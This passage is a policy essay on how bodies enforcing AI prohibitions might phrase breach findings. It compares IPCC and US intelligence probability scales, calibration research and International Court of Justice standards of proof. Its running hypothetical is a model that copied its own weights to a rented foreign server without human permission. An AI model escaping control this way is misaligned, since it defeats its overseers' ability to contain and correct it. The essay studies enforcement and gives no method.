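# Graded confidence terms or yes-or-no verdicts for breaches of AI prohibitions

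## What a breach finding says, and the two scales proposed for it

An AI red line is a prohibition, without exceptions, on a specified behaviour or use of AI. When somebody accuses a developer of crossing one, an investigating body has to publish a breach finding, which is a statement on whether the violation took place. The finding can be a verdict, which has two possible answers (breach, or no breach established), or a graded finding, which gives the likelihood of the breach, the strength of the evidence, or both. Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts already grade their findings in calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary with published definitions, but neither group designed its vocabulary for AI.

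Suppose states have agreed that no company may deploy an AI system able to copy itself to other computers without human permission. A competitor alleges that in June one developer's model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto a rented server abroad without human permission, and that the developer knew this and kept selling access to the model. Investigators obtain some of the logs and interview some of the staff. They could then announce a breach, announce that they have not established a breach, or call a breach "likely" or "likely, with low confidence".

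A finding of "breach" is clear to the states. "No breach established" is harder to interpret, because investigators could give that answer both when the logs show that the model never left its server and when half the logs are missing. How much doubt the phrase can hide depends on the standard of proof, which is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating an allegation as established. "Likely" places the accusation on a scale of probability, but a reader can't tell where without the table that defines the word. The fourth answer adds a remark about the evidence. Neither the climate panel nor the US intelligence agencies would readily let their authors print it in that form, although it looks like the most informative of the four.

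### Which prohibitions exist

The clearest binding example is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has outlawed eight practices since 2 February 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), lists them:

- subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques
- exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment
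- predictive policing
- facial recognition databases built by scraping images
- emotion inference at work or in education
- biometric categorisation to infer certain characteristics
- real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement

The last of these has exceptions, such as for a targeted search, and the ban on emotion inference allows medical and safety uses. So, strictly speaking, not every prohibition in Article 5 is a red line.

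The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that capability alone does not put a provider in breach. A provider is in breach if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It is also in breach if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can reach without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. The regulation's recitals describe adequate safeguards as ones that demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

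Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The first is how often an image tool produces a banned picture when users try to get one. The second is how sure the authority is that the provider broke the rule. An authority might establish beyond serious doubt that a tool produces banned images in 2% of attempts, but it would still have to decide whether 2% counts as reliable prevention. Likelihood terms and confidence levels describe the second probability, so they cannot settle what failure rate a rule tolerates.

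European enforcement currently ends in an ordinary legal decision. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share responsibility for enforcement, people can file complaints or go straight to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027.

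Outside Europe, the prohibitions are mostly proposals. In September 2025 two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which now has more than 300 prominent signatories. The organisations asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. They endorse no particular list, but their examples include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and building systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. They acknowledge that a binding AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories undertake to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but these technology-neutral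 commitments are less specific than a list of forbidden behaviours.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, there is no sign of the agreement that the campaign wanted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged governments on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, which he would hardly have done if they already had one. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that a day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, and repeated his call to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Those weapons have the longest diplomatic history of any candidate red line.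 The UN began discussing them in 2013, yet Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports a recent setback to a binding treaty.

The campaign's organisers had also described a more modest goal for the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states that would launch them. The closest result so far is a statement that 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued on 21 September, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but their statement lists no prohibitions and opens no negotiation. It binds nobody, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan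 Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had pressed for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Agreement among all UN members looks remote. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called it "almost impossible" on stage in Geneva in July (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

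An international body that issues findings on AI red lines therefore still has to be designed. The campaign's organisers want an impartial technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but they have not said what terms it would use in its findings. The burden of proof is also unsettled. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an international group of scientists, puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that they will not cross the lines. Under a rule like that, a finding of "no breach established" would not clear the developer in the invented case.

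### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and its authors have to describe findings of very uneven quality. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave them two separate measures. Confidence describes in words how well the evidence and agreement support a finding, while likelihood gives the probability of the outcome.

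Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade agreement as low, medium or high. Together, the grades give nine combinations, from low agreement on limited evidence to high agreement on robust evidence. Evidence is generally most robust when there are several consistent, independent lines of high-quality evidence.

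The position on the grid determines what the authors may write next. If agreement is high and evidence is robust, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these holds, they do so if they can, and otherwise give the grid labels, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". If agreement is low and evidence is limited, they give only the labels. The note has no specific rule for the other three combinations: medium agreement with medium evidence, medium agreement with limited evidence, and low agreement with medium evidence.

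The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence rises as evidence and agreement improve, but Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately left the relationship flexible, so two author teams could choose different levels for the same square of the grid. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them.

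Likelihood has a table, which authors may apply to a single event as well as to a measured quantity:

| IPCC likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
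| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms, which authors may use when appropriate.

The edges of these ranges are deliberately "fuzzy", and authors who know enough to give a number or a narrower range should prefer it to the graded term. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may drop the qualifiers and state a fact, so graded language still allows a plain "yes".

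Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that readers should not treat confidence as a probability. "High confidence" does not mean 80%, or any other number, so multiplying a 70% likelihood by some figure for "high confidence" gives a meaningless result. But when authors assign a likelihood to an event, their confidence should be high or very high, and they then need not state it. A bare "likely" from the IPCC therefore implies that the evidence is good. "Likely, with low confidence" fits this system poorly. Authors can technically use it, since they must state any confidence level below "high", but investigators with half the logs would normally have to stop at something like "limited evidence, medium agreement" and give no likelihood.

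Whatever they publish, authors should give readers a traceable account that describes the evidence and reasoning behind the grade. The note also suggests that group members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts, so that they don't talk each other into certainty. Both practices would be easy to use in a breach inquiry. The idea of agreement is harder to apply, because a climate chapter can draw on a whole published literature, while an inquiry into one developer may have five investigators and a single set of logs.

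### The intelligence scale

US intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, and the directive replaced a version of 2007. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
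|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of terms, and requires a disclaimer if they mix them. The scale stops at 1% and 99%, with no term for certainty in either direction. This suits an agency that estimates from secret and partial sources better than it suits a tribunal. The directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so even in intelligence work it was never a code for deciding who has broken the law.

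ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment about it, which rests on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, "A breach is likely, with low confidence" breaks this rule, but "A breach is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment, because half the logs are missing" complies.

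The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The sharpest complaint about this comes from researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains the intelligence agencies' staff. In a paper with an information cut-off of April 2019, which ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, they called implementation of the 2007 version "a struggle" because it "did not define confidence levels". Most agencies used the same three labels but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, and most products seemed to end up at "moderate".

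The rule about separate sentences came from the same confusion. Senior readers had complained that they could not follow statements of confidence, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate them from statements of likelihood. The 2015 directive adopted this instruction. The researchers think it did not end the confusion, and they make a good case that separate sentences alone could not, because the considerations that make an event look probable are largely the ones that make an analyst confident. They quote an analyst who said the agencies were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

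This is a serious gap for a breach finding. A developer whom a panel accuses with "moderate confidence" is entitled to ask what would have made the confidence low, and ICD 203 provides no common answer. The IPCC grid at least provides the factors for an answer, though two teams may combine them differently.

### The same number on both scales

Suppose the investigators of the self-copying model conclude, on good evidence, that the probability of a breach is 60%. Under ICD 203 they must call it "likely" or "probable". In the IPCC table "likely" starts at 66%, so they would have to write "about as likely as not" or use the additional term "more likely than not".

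The difference between the scales grows when they are also applied to the developer's innocence. If a breach has a probability of 60%, innocence has a probability of 40%. ICD 203 calls the breach "likely" and the innocence "unlikely", while the main IPCC scale calls both "about as likely as not". One newspaper could correctly report that the developer had probably committed a breach, and another, using the other scale, that breach and innocence were about equally likely.

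The two scales also differ at higher probabilities. An intelligence analyst calls an 85% probability "very likely", while a climate author calls it "likely". The ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 80%.

The two scales also arrange their ranges differently. The ICD 203 ranges meet only at their edges, so "likely" excludes anything above 80%. The IPCC ranges are nested, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "extremely likely", "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not" all at once. An IPCC "likely" therefore has a lower limit but no upper one. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to use the language that conveys the most information, which should mean the narrowest term that fits, but a broader term would still be true.

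Both choices of numbers are defensible. "Likely" in ICD 203 can convey a modest lean that "about as likely as not" would hide on the other scale. But it also allows a body to call a breach "likely" when there is a 45% chance that the accused did nothing wrong, which seems like too much doubt for the word to cover in an accusation, as opposed to a forecast. An agreement on AI red lines would have to state which definition of "likely" it uses, and experiments would have to test whether readers absorb that definition.

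### Even odds, high confidence

Two coins illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. The first has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses. An observer can say with high confidence that its chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, because the statistical error on that figure is about half a percentage point. The second coin is visibly bent and has never been tossed. An observer who doesn't know which side the bend favors would also put the chance of heads at 50%, but with very low confidence.

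What separates the two cases is how the estimate reacts to news. Let each coin come up heads twice in a row. A standard way to update, Laplace's rule, starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible and gives the chance of another head as

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

For the bent coin this is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. For the well-tested coin it is (5,002 + 1) / (10,002 + 2), or 50.01%. The two tosses change the estimate for the bent coin far more than the estimate for the well-tested one.

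The inquiry into the developer could arrive at even odds in two ways. Investigators might recover the exact model, rerun it 10,000 times under the June conditions, and find that it copies itself out in half the runs. If the only log of the original run is gone, the chance that it copied itself out that day is about even, and more reruns will not change the figure much. Or investigators might have two anonymous witnesses who contradict each other, and put the chance at about even while knowing that a third witness could change that estimate greatly. ICD 203 allows "roughly even chance" in both cases and leaves the difference to a second sentence on confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "about as likely as not" for cases like the reruns and forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge.

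The two measures are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University researchers illustrate this with two imaginary estimates. An estimate that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, is plausible, but they call it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, with low confidence. Poor evidence can leave an investigator at even odds but cannot justify a probability of 95%. "Likely, with low confidence" lies between those cases, and a body that published it would have to explain why it put the probability above even odds.

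There are three main views on what such a body should publish. The first is that it should replace the verdict with a graded finding, so that governments and the public see how probable the breach is and how good the evidence is. The second is that it should keep the yes-or-no verdict, because a prohibition without exceptions needs an answer that states can act on. The third is that the work should be split between a technical "finding body" that grades the facts and a legal or political "deciding body" that declares a breach and its consequences.

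## The case for graded findings in place of verdicts

Any yes-or-no verdict discards part of what the investigators learned. Suppose the body that polices the invented ban on self-copying declares a breach only when it is at least 90% sure. It investigates two developers and puts the probability of a breach at 30% for the first and 85% for the second. It must report "no breach established" for both, although the second probably broke the rule and the first probably did not. Governments can't tell the two cases apart, and neither can customers deciding whether to keep using the models.

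Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. If the body declared a breach whenever it estimated the probability at above 50%, a developer at 55% would receive the same finding as one at 99%. The body could instead publish the estimate, with a statement about the evidence behind it, and let governments decide how much doubt they can accept for each possible response.

### Responses that fit the doubt

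Governments can do several things about a suspected breach. They can send written questions, demand an inspection, suspend access to the model or impose sanctions, and these do very different amounts of harm to a developer who turns out to be innocent. In a simple cost-benefit model, a response is worth making when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

where p is the probability of a breach, B is the good that the response does if the developer is guilty, and H is the harm that it does if the developer is innocent. Rearranging gives a minimum probability of H / (H + B). The weights below are invented, and governments would have to negotiate real ones:

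| Response | Harm if innocent (H) | Benefit if guilty (B) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Inspection | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Suspension of access | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Sanctions | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Under these weights, governments would question and inspect the 30% developer, and would also suspend access to the 85% developer's model. A single 90% threshold is right for sanctions but much too high for everything else. Investigators can ask questions and inspect before they reach a verdict, so grading helps most after the inquiry ends. A finding of 85% would then give governments a reason to suspend access, which "no breach established" would not.

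The confidence level would also help governments decide which developers to inspect. If two developers are each judged 30% likely to have committed a breach, but one has complete logs and the other is missing half of its logs, the second is the better target for an inspection because its estimate could still change a lot.

None of this makes the prohibition itself a matter of degree, and the ban on self-copying would still have no exceptions.

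### From Kent's odds table to the 1976 trial

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that a body enforcing AI red lines should grade its breach findings, or that an arms control body should replace verdicts with graded findings. The case for grading therefore has to draw on US intelligence analysis, where people have argued over graded language since the early 1950s.

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), traced his interest in the subject to an estimate of March 1951. He sat on the board that oversaw the national intelligence estimates, which had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members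 what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, though they had all approved the wording.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, responded with a table. They first collected eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but dropped this version because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. For the second version, they started from the numbers and set five grades, running from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They kept the word "possible" for important matters on which they did not have the evidence to give odds. A breach inquiry would need a similar category for allegations it cannot yet assess.

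Kent meant his terms for judgments about existing facts as well as forecasts. In one of his examples, a reconnaissance photograph shows an airfield with only military aircraft and a support area like those of known military bases, but nobody has confirmed what the airfield is for. The evidence makes the case for a military airfield "90 percent of the way", so the analyst writes that it is "almost certainly" one. Investigators of an alleged breach by an AI developer are in a similar position, because the breach either happened or did not, and they have to infer which from incomplete evidence.

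He also noticed that under his own table, an analyst who sees a 30% chance that something important is true has to call it "improbable", and readers will probably take that as more dismissive than the analyst intended. This would matter a great deal for AI red lines. Most governments would be alarmed by a 30% chance that a model had copied itself onto a foreign server, but they might not be if they were told that a breach was "improbable".

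Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on a compulsory vocabulary. But vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean good odds, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

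In January 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further than Kent and began a trial of percentages for judgments in selected reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the trial, using declassified files and interviews. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained for more than a year about phrases like "it is believed". Along with each percentage, analysts gave a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters. From July the DIA put percentages on all major judgments in one series of reports and dropped the letters.

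The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why it ended. The most likely explanation is that Ellsworth left in January 1977, the DIA's director left seven months later, and a study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. One analyst from the period blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track whether its judgments came true.

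The trial shows that an agency can publish graded judgments routinely and that some officials will welcome them. It can't show that the percentages were accurate, because nobody scored them consistently. Only one in six recipients answered the survey, so it is weak evidence even that the percentages were popular. The dislike of the letters is a problem for anyone who wants breach findings to carry a confidence level too.

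The closest example in the AI field is a 2024 proposal that safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when they write about risk for the public. Its rationale is that AI safety has become as controversial as climate science, and that most lay disagreement comes from honest confusion, which clearer terms could reduce. The proposal is about estimates of risk, not breaches. An acknowledged weakness is that the terms are coarse at the extremes, since "virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.99%. A reviewer suggested putting the number in brackets after the term. That would also reduce Kent's problem, because "unlikely (30%)" is harder to dismiss than "unlikely".

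### How well experts grade

Graded findings are useful only if the grades carry information. Researchers often test this with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take ten accusations that a panel grades at 60%, of which six turn out to be true. Each true one scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each false one scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the average is

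(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

If the panel had claimed 90% for all ten, the average would have been (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Exaggerating its confidence would therefore worsen the panel's average, and claiming only 50% would also worsen it slightly.

The most encouraging results come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, but the finished reports left them out. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Likely events happened more often than they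 had said, and unlikely ones less often. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and excess caution in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

The 2014 results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When Mandel and Barnes gave those forecasts partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090. More seriously, they scored only forecasts. About a quarter of the judgments in the reports were explanations, such as what had probably caused a past event, and Mandel and Barnes did not test these. A breach finding is more like these explanations than like a forecast.

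Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy people lose when they round their estimates. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a US-funded forecasting tournament, and rounded each one to the midpoint of a wider range. The average Brier score got 31.4% worse with two ranges, below and above 50%, and 11.8% worse with three, which roughly match low, moderate and high confidence. With the seven official ranges of ICD 203, it got 0.7% worse. The tournament's best forecasters lost more accuracy at every step, including 6.1% on the official scale, because rounding removed more detail from their estimates.

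These figures favour grading over a yes-or-no answer, though a verdict with a 90% threshold differs from rounding at 50%. They give much less reason to prefer percentages to a well-designed set of words, because seven terms are almost as informative as percentages for ordinary forecasters. Friedman and colleagues expect present and past facts to be easier to grade than future ones, but had no data on this.

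Newer evidence suggests they may have been too hopeful. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who judged the chances that various statements, mostly about current facts, were true. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The larger error at the high end means the officials were especially prone to believe false statements, which in a breach inquiry would mean accusing innocent developers.

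The officials answered survey questions quickly, while managers and often other experts reviewed the Canadian forecasts. That difference probably explains a good part of the gap, and two minutes of training noticeably reduced the officials' overconfidence. Even so, a "90%" from an inexperienced panel's first inquiry does not deserve to be taken literally.

Overconfidence is not a reason to prefer verdicts, however. If a panel as overconfident as the officials declared a breach whenever it felt 90% sure, it would be wrong in about four of ten such cases, and readers would not know it had any doubt. If the panel published its grades, someone could at least discover the bias and correct for it.

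### Proving a graded finding wrong

Critics can object that a hedged finding is never wrong. If a body calls a breach "likely" and the developer later proves its innocence, the body can answer that "likely" allowed for that possibility. The objection is fair for a single case, and Kent himself criticized analysts for choosing phrases that relieved them of responsibility.

Graded findings can be tested by scoring them in bulk. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that intelligence agencies could do this without changing how they write. They include judgments about existing facts, such as the 2007 US estimate that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. A small record can reveal a large error. Suppose a panel grades ten unrelated accusations at 90% and only six prove true. A well-calibrated panel would do that badly only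 about 1% of the time, so the panel is almost certainly overconfident. Smaller errors, such as saying 90% when the true rate is 80%, would take dozens of cases to detect.

This defence works only if the truth eventually comes out in enough cases, and for AI breaches it may not. But verdicts are no better in this respect. A verdict of "breach" has the advantage that it can be proved false, but "no breach established" almost never can be. If the missing logs surface two years later and show that the model did escape, the body can still correctly say that nobody had established it at the time.

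### Hiding behind the grade

The other objection is political. A developer found 85% likely to have breached a prohibition will tell the press that even the investigators aren't certain, and its home government may repeat this as a reason to do nothing.

A developer found 85% likely to have committed a breach would surely point to the 15% doubt. But under a 90% threshold, the same developer would receive "no breach established" and could announce that the inquiry had cleared it, which is a far better defence. Graded findings also allow flat accusations, since a breach body could adopt the IPCC's rule of dropping the qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming.

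Governments could also make the excuse less useful by agreeing on the responses beforehand. If a treaty provides for suspension when the probability of a breach reaches 60%, governments have already accepted the remaining doubt, and a developer assessed at 85% gains nothing by pointing to it. The treaty would need a separate rule for developers who withhold evidence, because a company might otherwise get a lower grade by deleting its logs. For example, low confidence caused by missing logs could trigger an inspection whatever the probability of a breach.

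Fixed thresholds would bring a problem of their own. A developer at 62% would have every reason to lobby for 58%.

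## The case for keeping a yes-or-no verdict

The main argument for keeping a yes-or-no verdict is that existing international rules on what a state owes after breaking an obligation, and on what other states may do in response, apply only if there was a breach. Unless a treaty sets probability thresholds, it makes no legal difference whether investigators put the probability of a breach at 58% or 62%. Defenders of the verdict can draw on court judgments going back to 1949, though none of those discussed here is about AI.

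### What follows from a breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 12, a breach is conduct that does not conform to what the obligation requires, and none of these definitions allows for a probability.

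The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them and left open whether to adopt them later. But some of the articles reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The article on reparation is one of these, according to the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* (2022), a judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in a war there.

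A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is still going on and make full reparation, for example by restoring what it took or paying compensation. The injured state may also take countermeasures to push the wrongdoer back into compliance. These are acts that would normally break the injured state's own obligations, such as suspending a trade agreement. Article 49 allows them only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. The commission warns in its commentary that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it has misjudged the facts, it may itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

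Suppose an inspectorate reports a 70% chance that a government laboratory broke the ban on self-copying models. The government can't stop 70% of a breach, and no rule in the articles makes it owe 70% of the damages. Another state that takes countermeasures has a 30% chance of breaking the law itself. The finding is informative about the facts, but it doesn't define what the accused government must do or clearly permit other governments to act.

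This argument doesn't cover every response. Any state may ask questions, and unless it has promised otherwise, it may cut off aid or refuse to buy a model. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. They require no breach, so a state can base them on a graded finding.

States may also agree on special rules for a particular treaty, such as suspending access when the probability of a breach reaches 60%. But a 60% threshold is a standard of proof, and somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets it. A schedule of responses, which supporters of grading might want, is therefore a series of yes-or-no decisions with different standards. The remaining dispute is whether the body should publish the probability as well as the decisions.

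### How the International Court of Justice deals with doubt

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states, often on incomplete evidence. Its judges account for doubt through the standard of proof, then answer yes or no. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) distinguishes three standards. A prima facie case needs only enough evidence to raise an issue worth deciding. Under the preponderance standard, one side's evidence must outweigh the other's. Proof beyond reasonable doubt must establish a fact to near-certainty. The court has not committed to one standard, and lawyers disagree about whether any of them corresponds to a numerical probability.

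The International Court of Justice's first case shows how a yes-or-no verdict can work well. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, killing or injuring 86 men by Britain's count. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships that left port about four days before the explosions. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges rejected the charge because an accusation of such gravity required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

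Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges refused to presume that Albania knew merely because it controlled the waters. But that control made direct proof hard to obtain, so they let Britain rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

The inferences were strong. Albania had watched the strait so closely that its coastal forces fired towards British cruisers that May. Its later protest about British minesweeping did not mention the minefield. Experts estimated that the minelayers spent at least two hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the shore. The experts also sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible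 because it had not warned the ships.

The judges thus answered "no" on connivance and "yes" on knowledge. A graded report would have used two different likelihood terms, but the choice of charge conveyed some of the same information. An AI treaty could likewise create two offences, one for deliberately letting a model copy itself and another for continuing to sell access after finding out that it had. In the invented case, investigators might be able to prove only the second. A verdict of "no breach established" on the first would then hide much less of what they had found.

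The International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* case gives weaker support for yes-or-no verdicts. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the US flag, and in April 1988 a mine damaged a US warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms within four days of each incident, calling the attacks self-defence. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) reports that the judges found the evidence about the missile insufficient, so the burden of proof "has not been discharged".

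The evidence about the mine was better. Similar mines in the same area had serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian vessel. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They also rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had breached a treaty on freedom of commerce, so the United States owed nothing. Self-defence also follows different rules from countermeasures. Still, the case illustrates the risk of acting on one's own assessment. The United States reached its conclusion within days, and about fifteen years later the court found its proof inadequate.

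Judge Higgins voted with the majority, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) she complained that her colleagues had never stated the standard of proof. Without it, she wrote, nobody could know why "highly suggestive" evidence had failed. It might well have passed a preponderance test. She also thought the judgment treated the evidence unevenly, because it gave fifteen paragraphs to the confused evidence about the missile and only one to the consistent evidence about the mine. Likewise, if a body that rules on AI red lines doesn't publish its standard of proof, its "no" will be as hard to interpret as an undefined "unlikely".

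In 2007 the International Court of Justice decided whether Serbia was responsible for genocide in Bosnia. The court has asked for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations, whereas "sufficient" evidence may be enough in other disputes, as Bills explains in a thesis on its standards. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duties to prevent it and to cooperate fully with the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Palassis, 2017). The failure to prevent concerned the genocide in Srebrenica, according to the press release on *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). As in 1949, the court found the accused state responsible on a lesser charge but not on the gravest one.

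In its 2022 judgment on Uganda, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the standard of proof may vary with the gravity of the acts alleged. This is sensible, but governments would presumably draw red lines around the worst things that AI could do, so the most dangerous breaches would be the hardest to establish.

### Deterrence, equal treatment and fairness

The most direct way to give a "70% breach" a consequence would be to scale the penalty, so that the developer pays 70% of the fine. Supporters of graded findings need not want this, and it turns out to deter poorly. Suppose a body investigates 200 developers, of whom 100 broke the rule, and its estimates are well calibrated:

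| Evidence | Guilty developers | Innocent developers | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Mixed | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Weak | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The full fine is $100 million. A developer deciding whether to break the rule should care about the gap between what guilty and innocent developers pay on average:

| Penalty rule | Average if guilty | Average if innocent | Gap |
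|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scaled to probability | $83 million | $17 million | $66 million |
| Full fine at 90% or above | $76 million | $4 million | $72 million |
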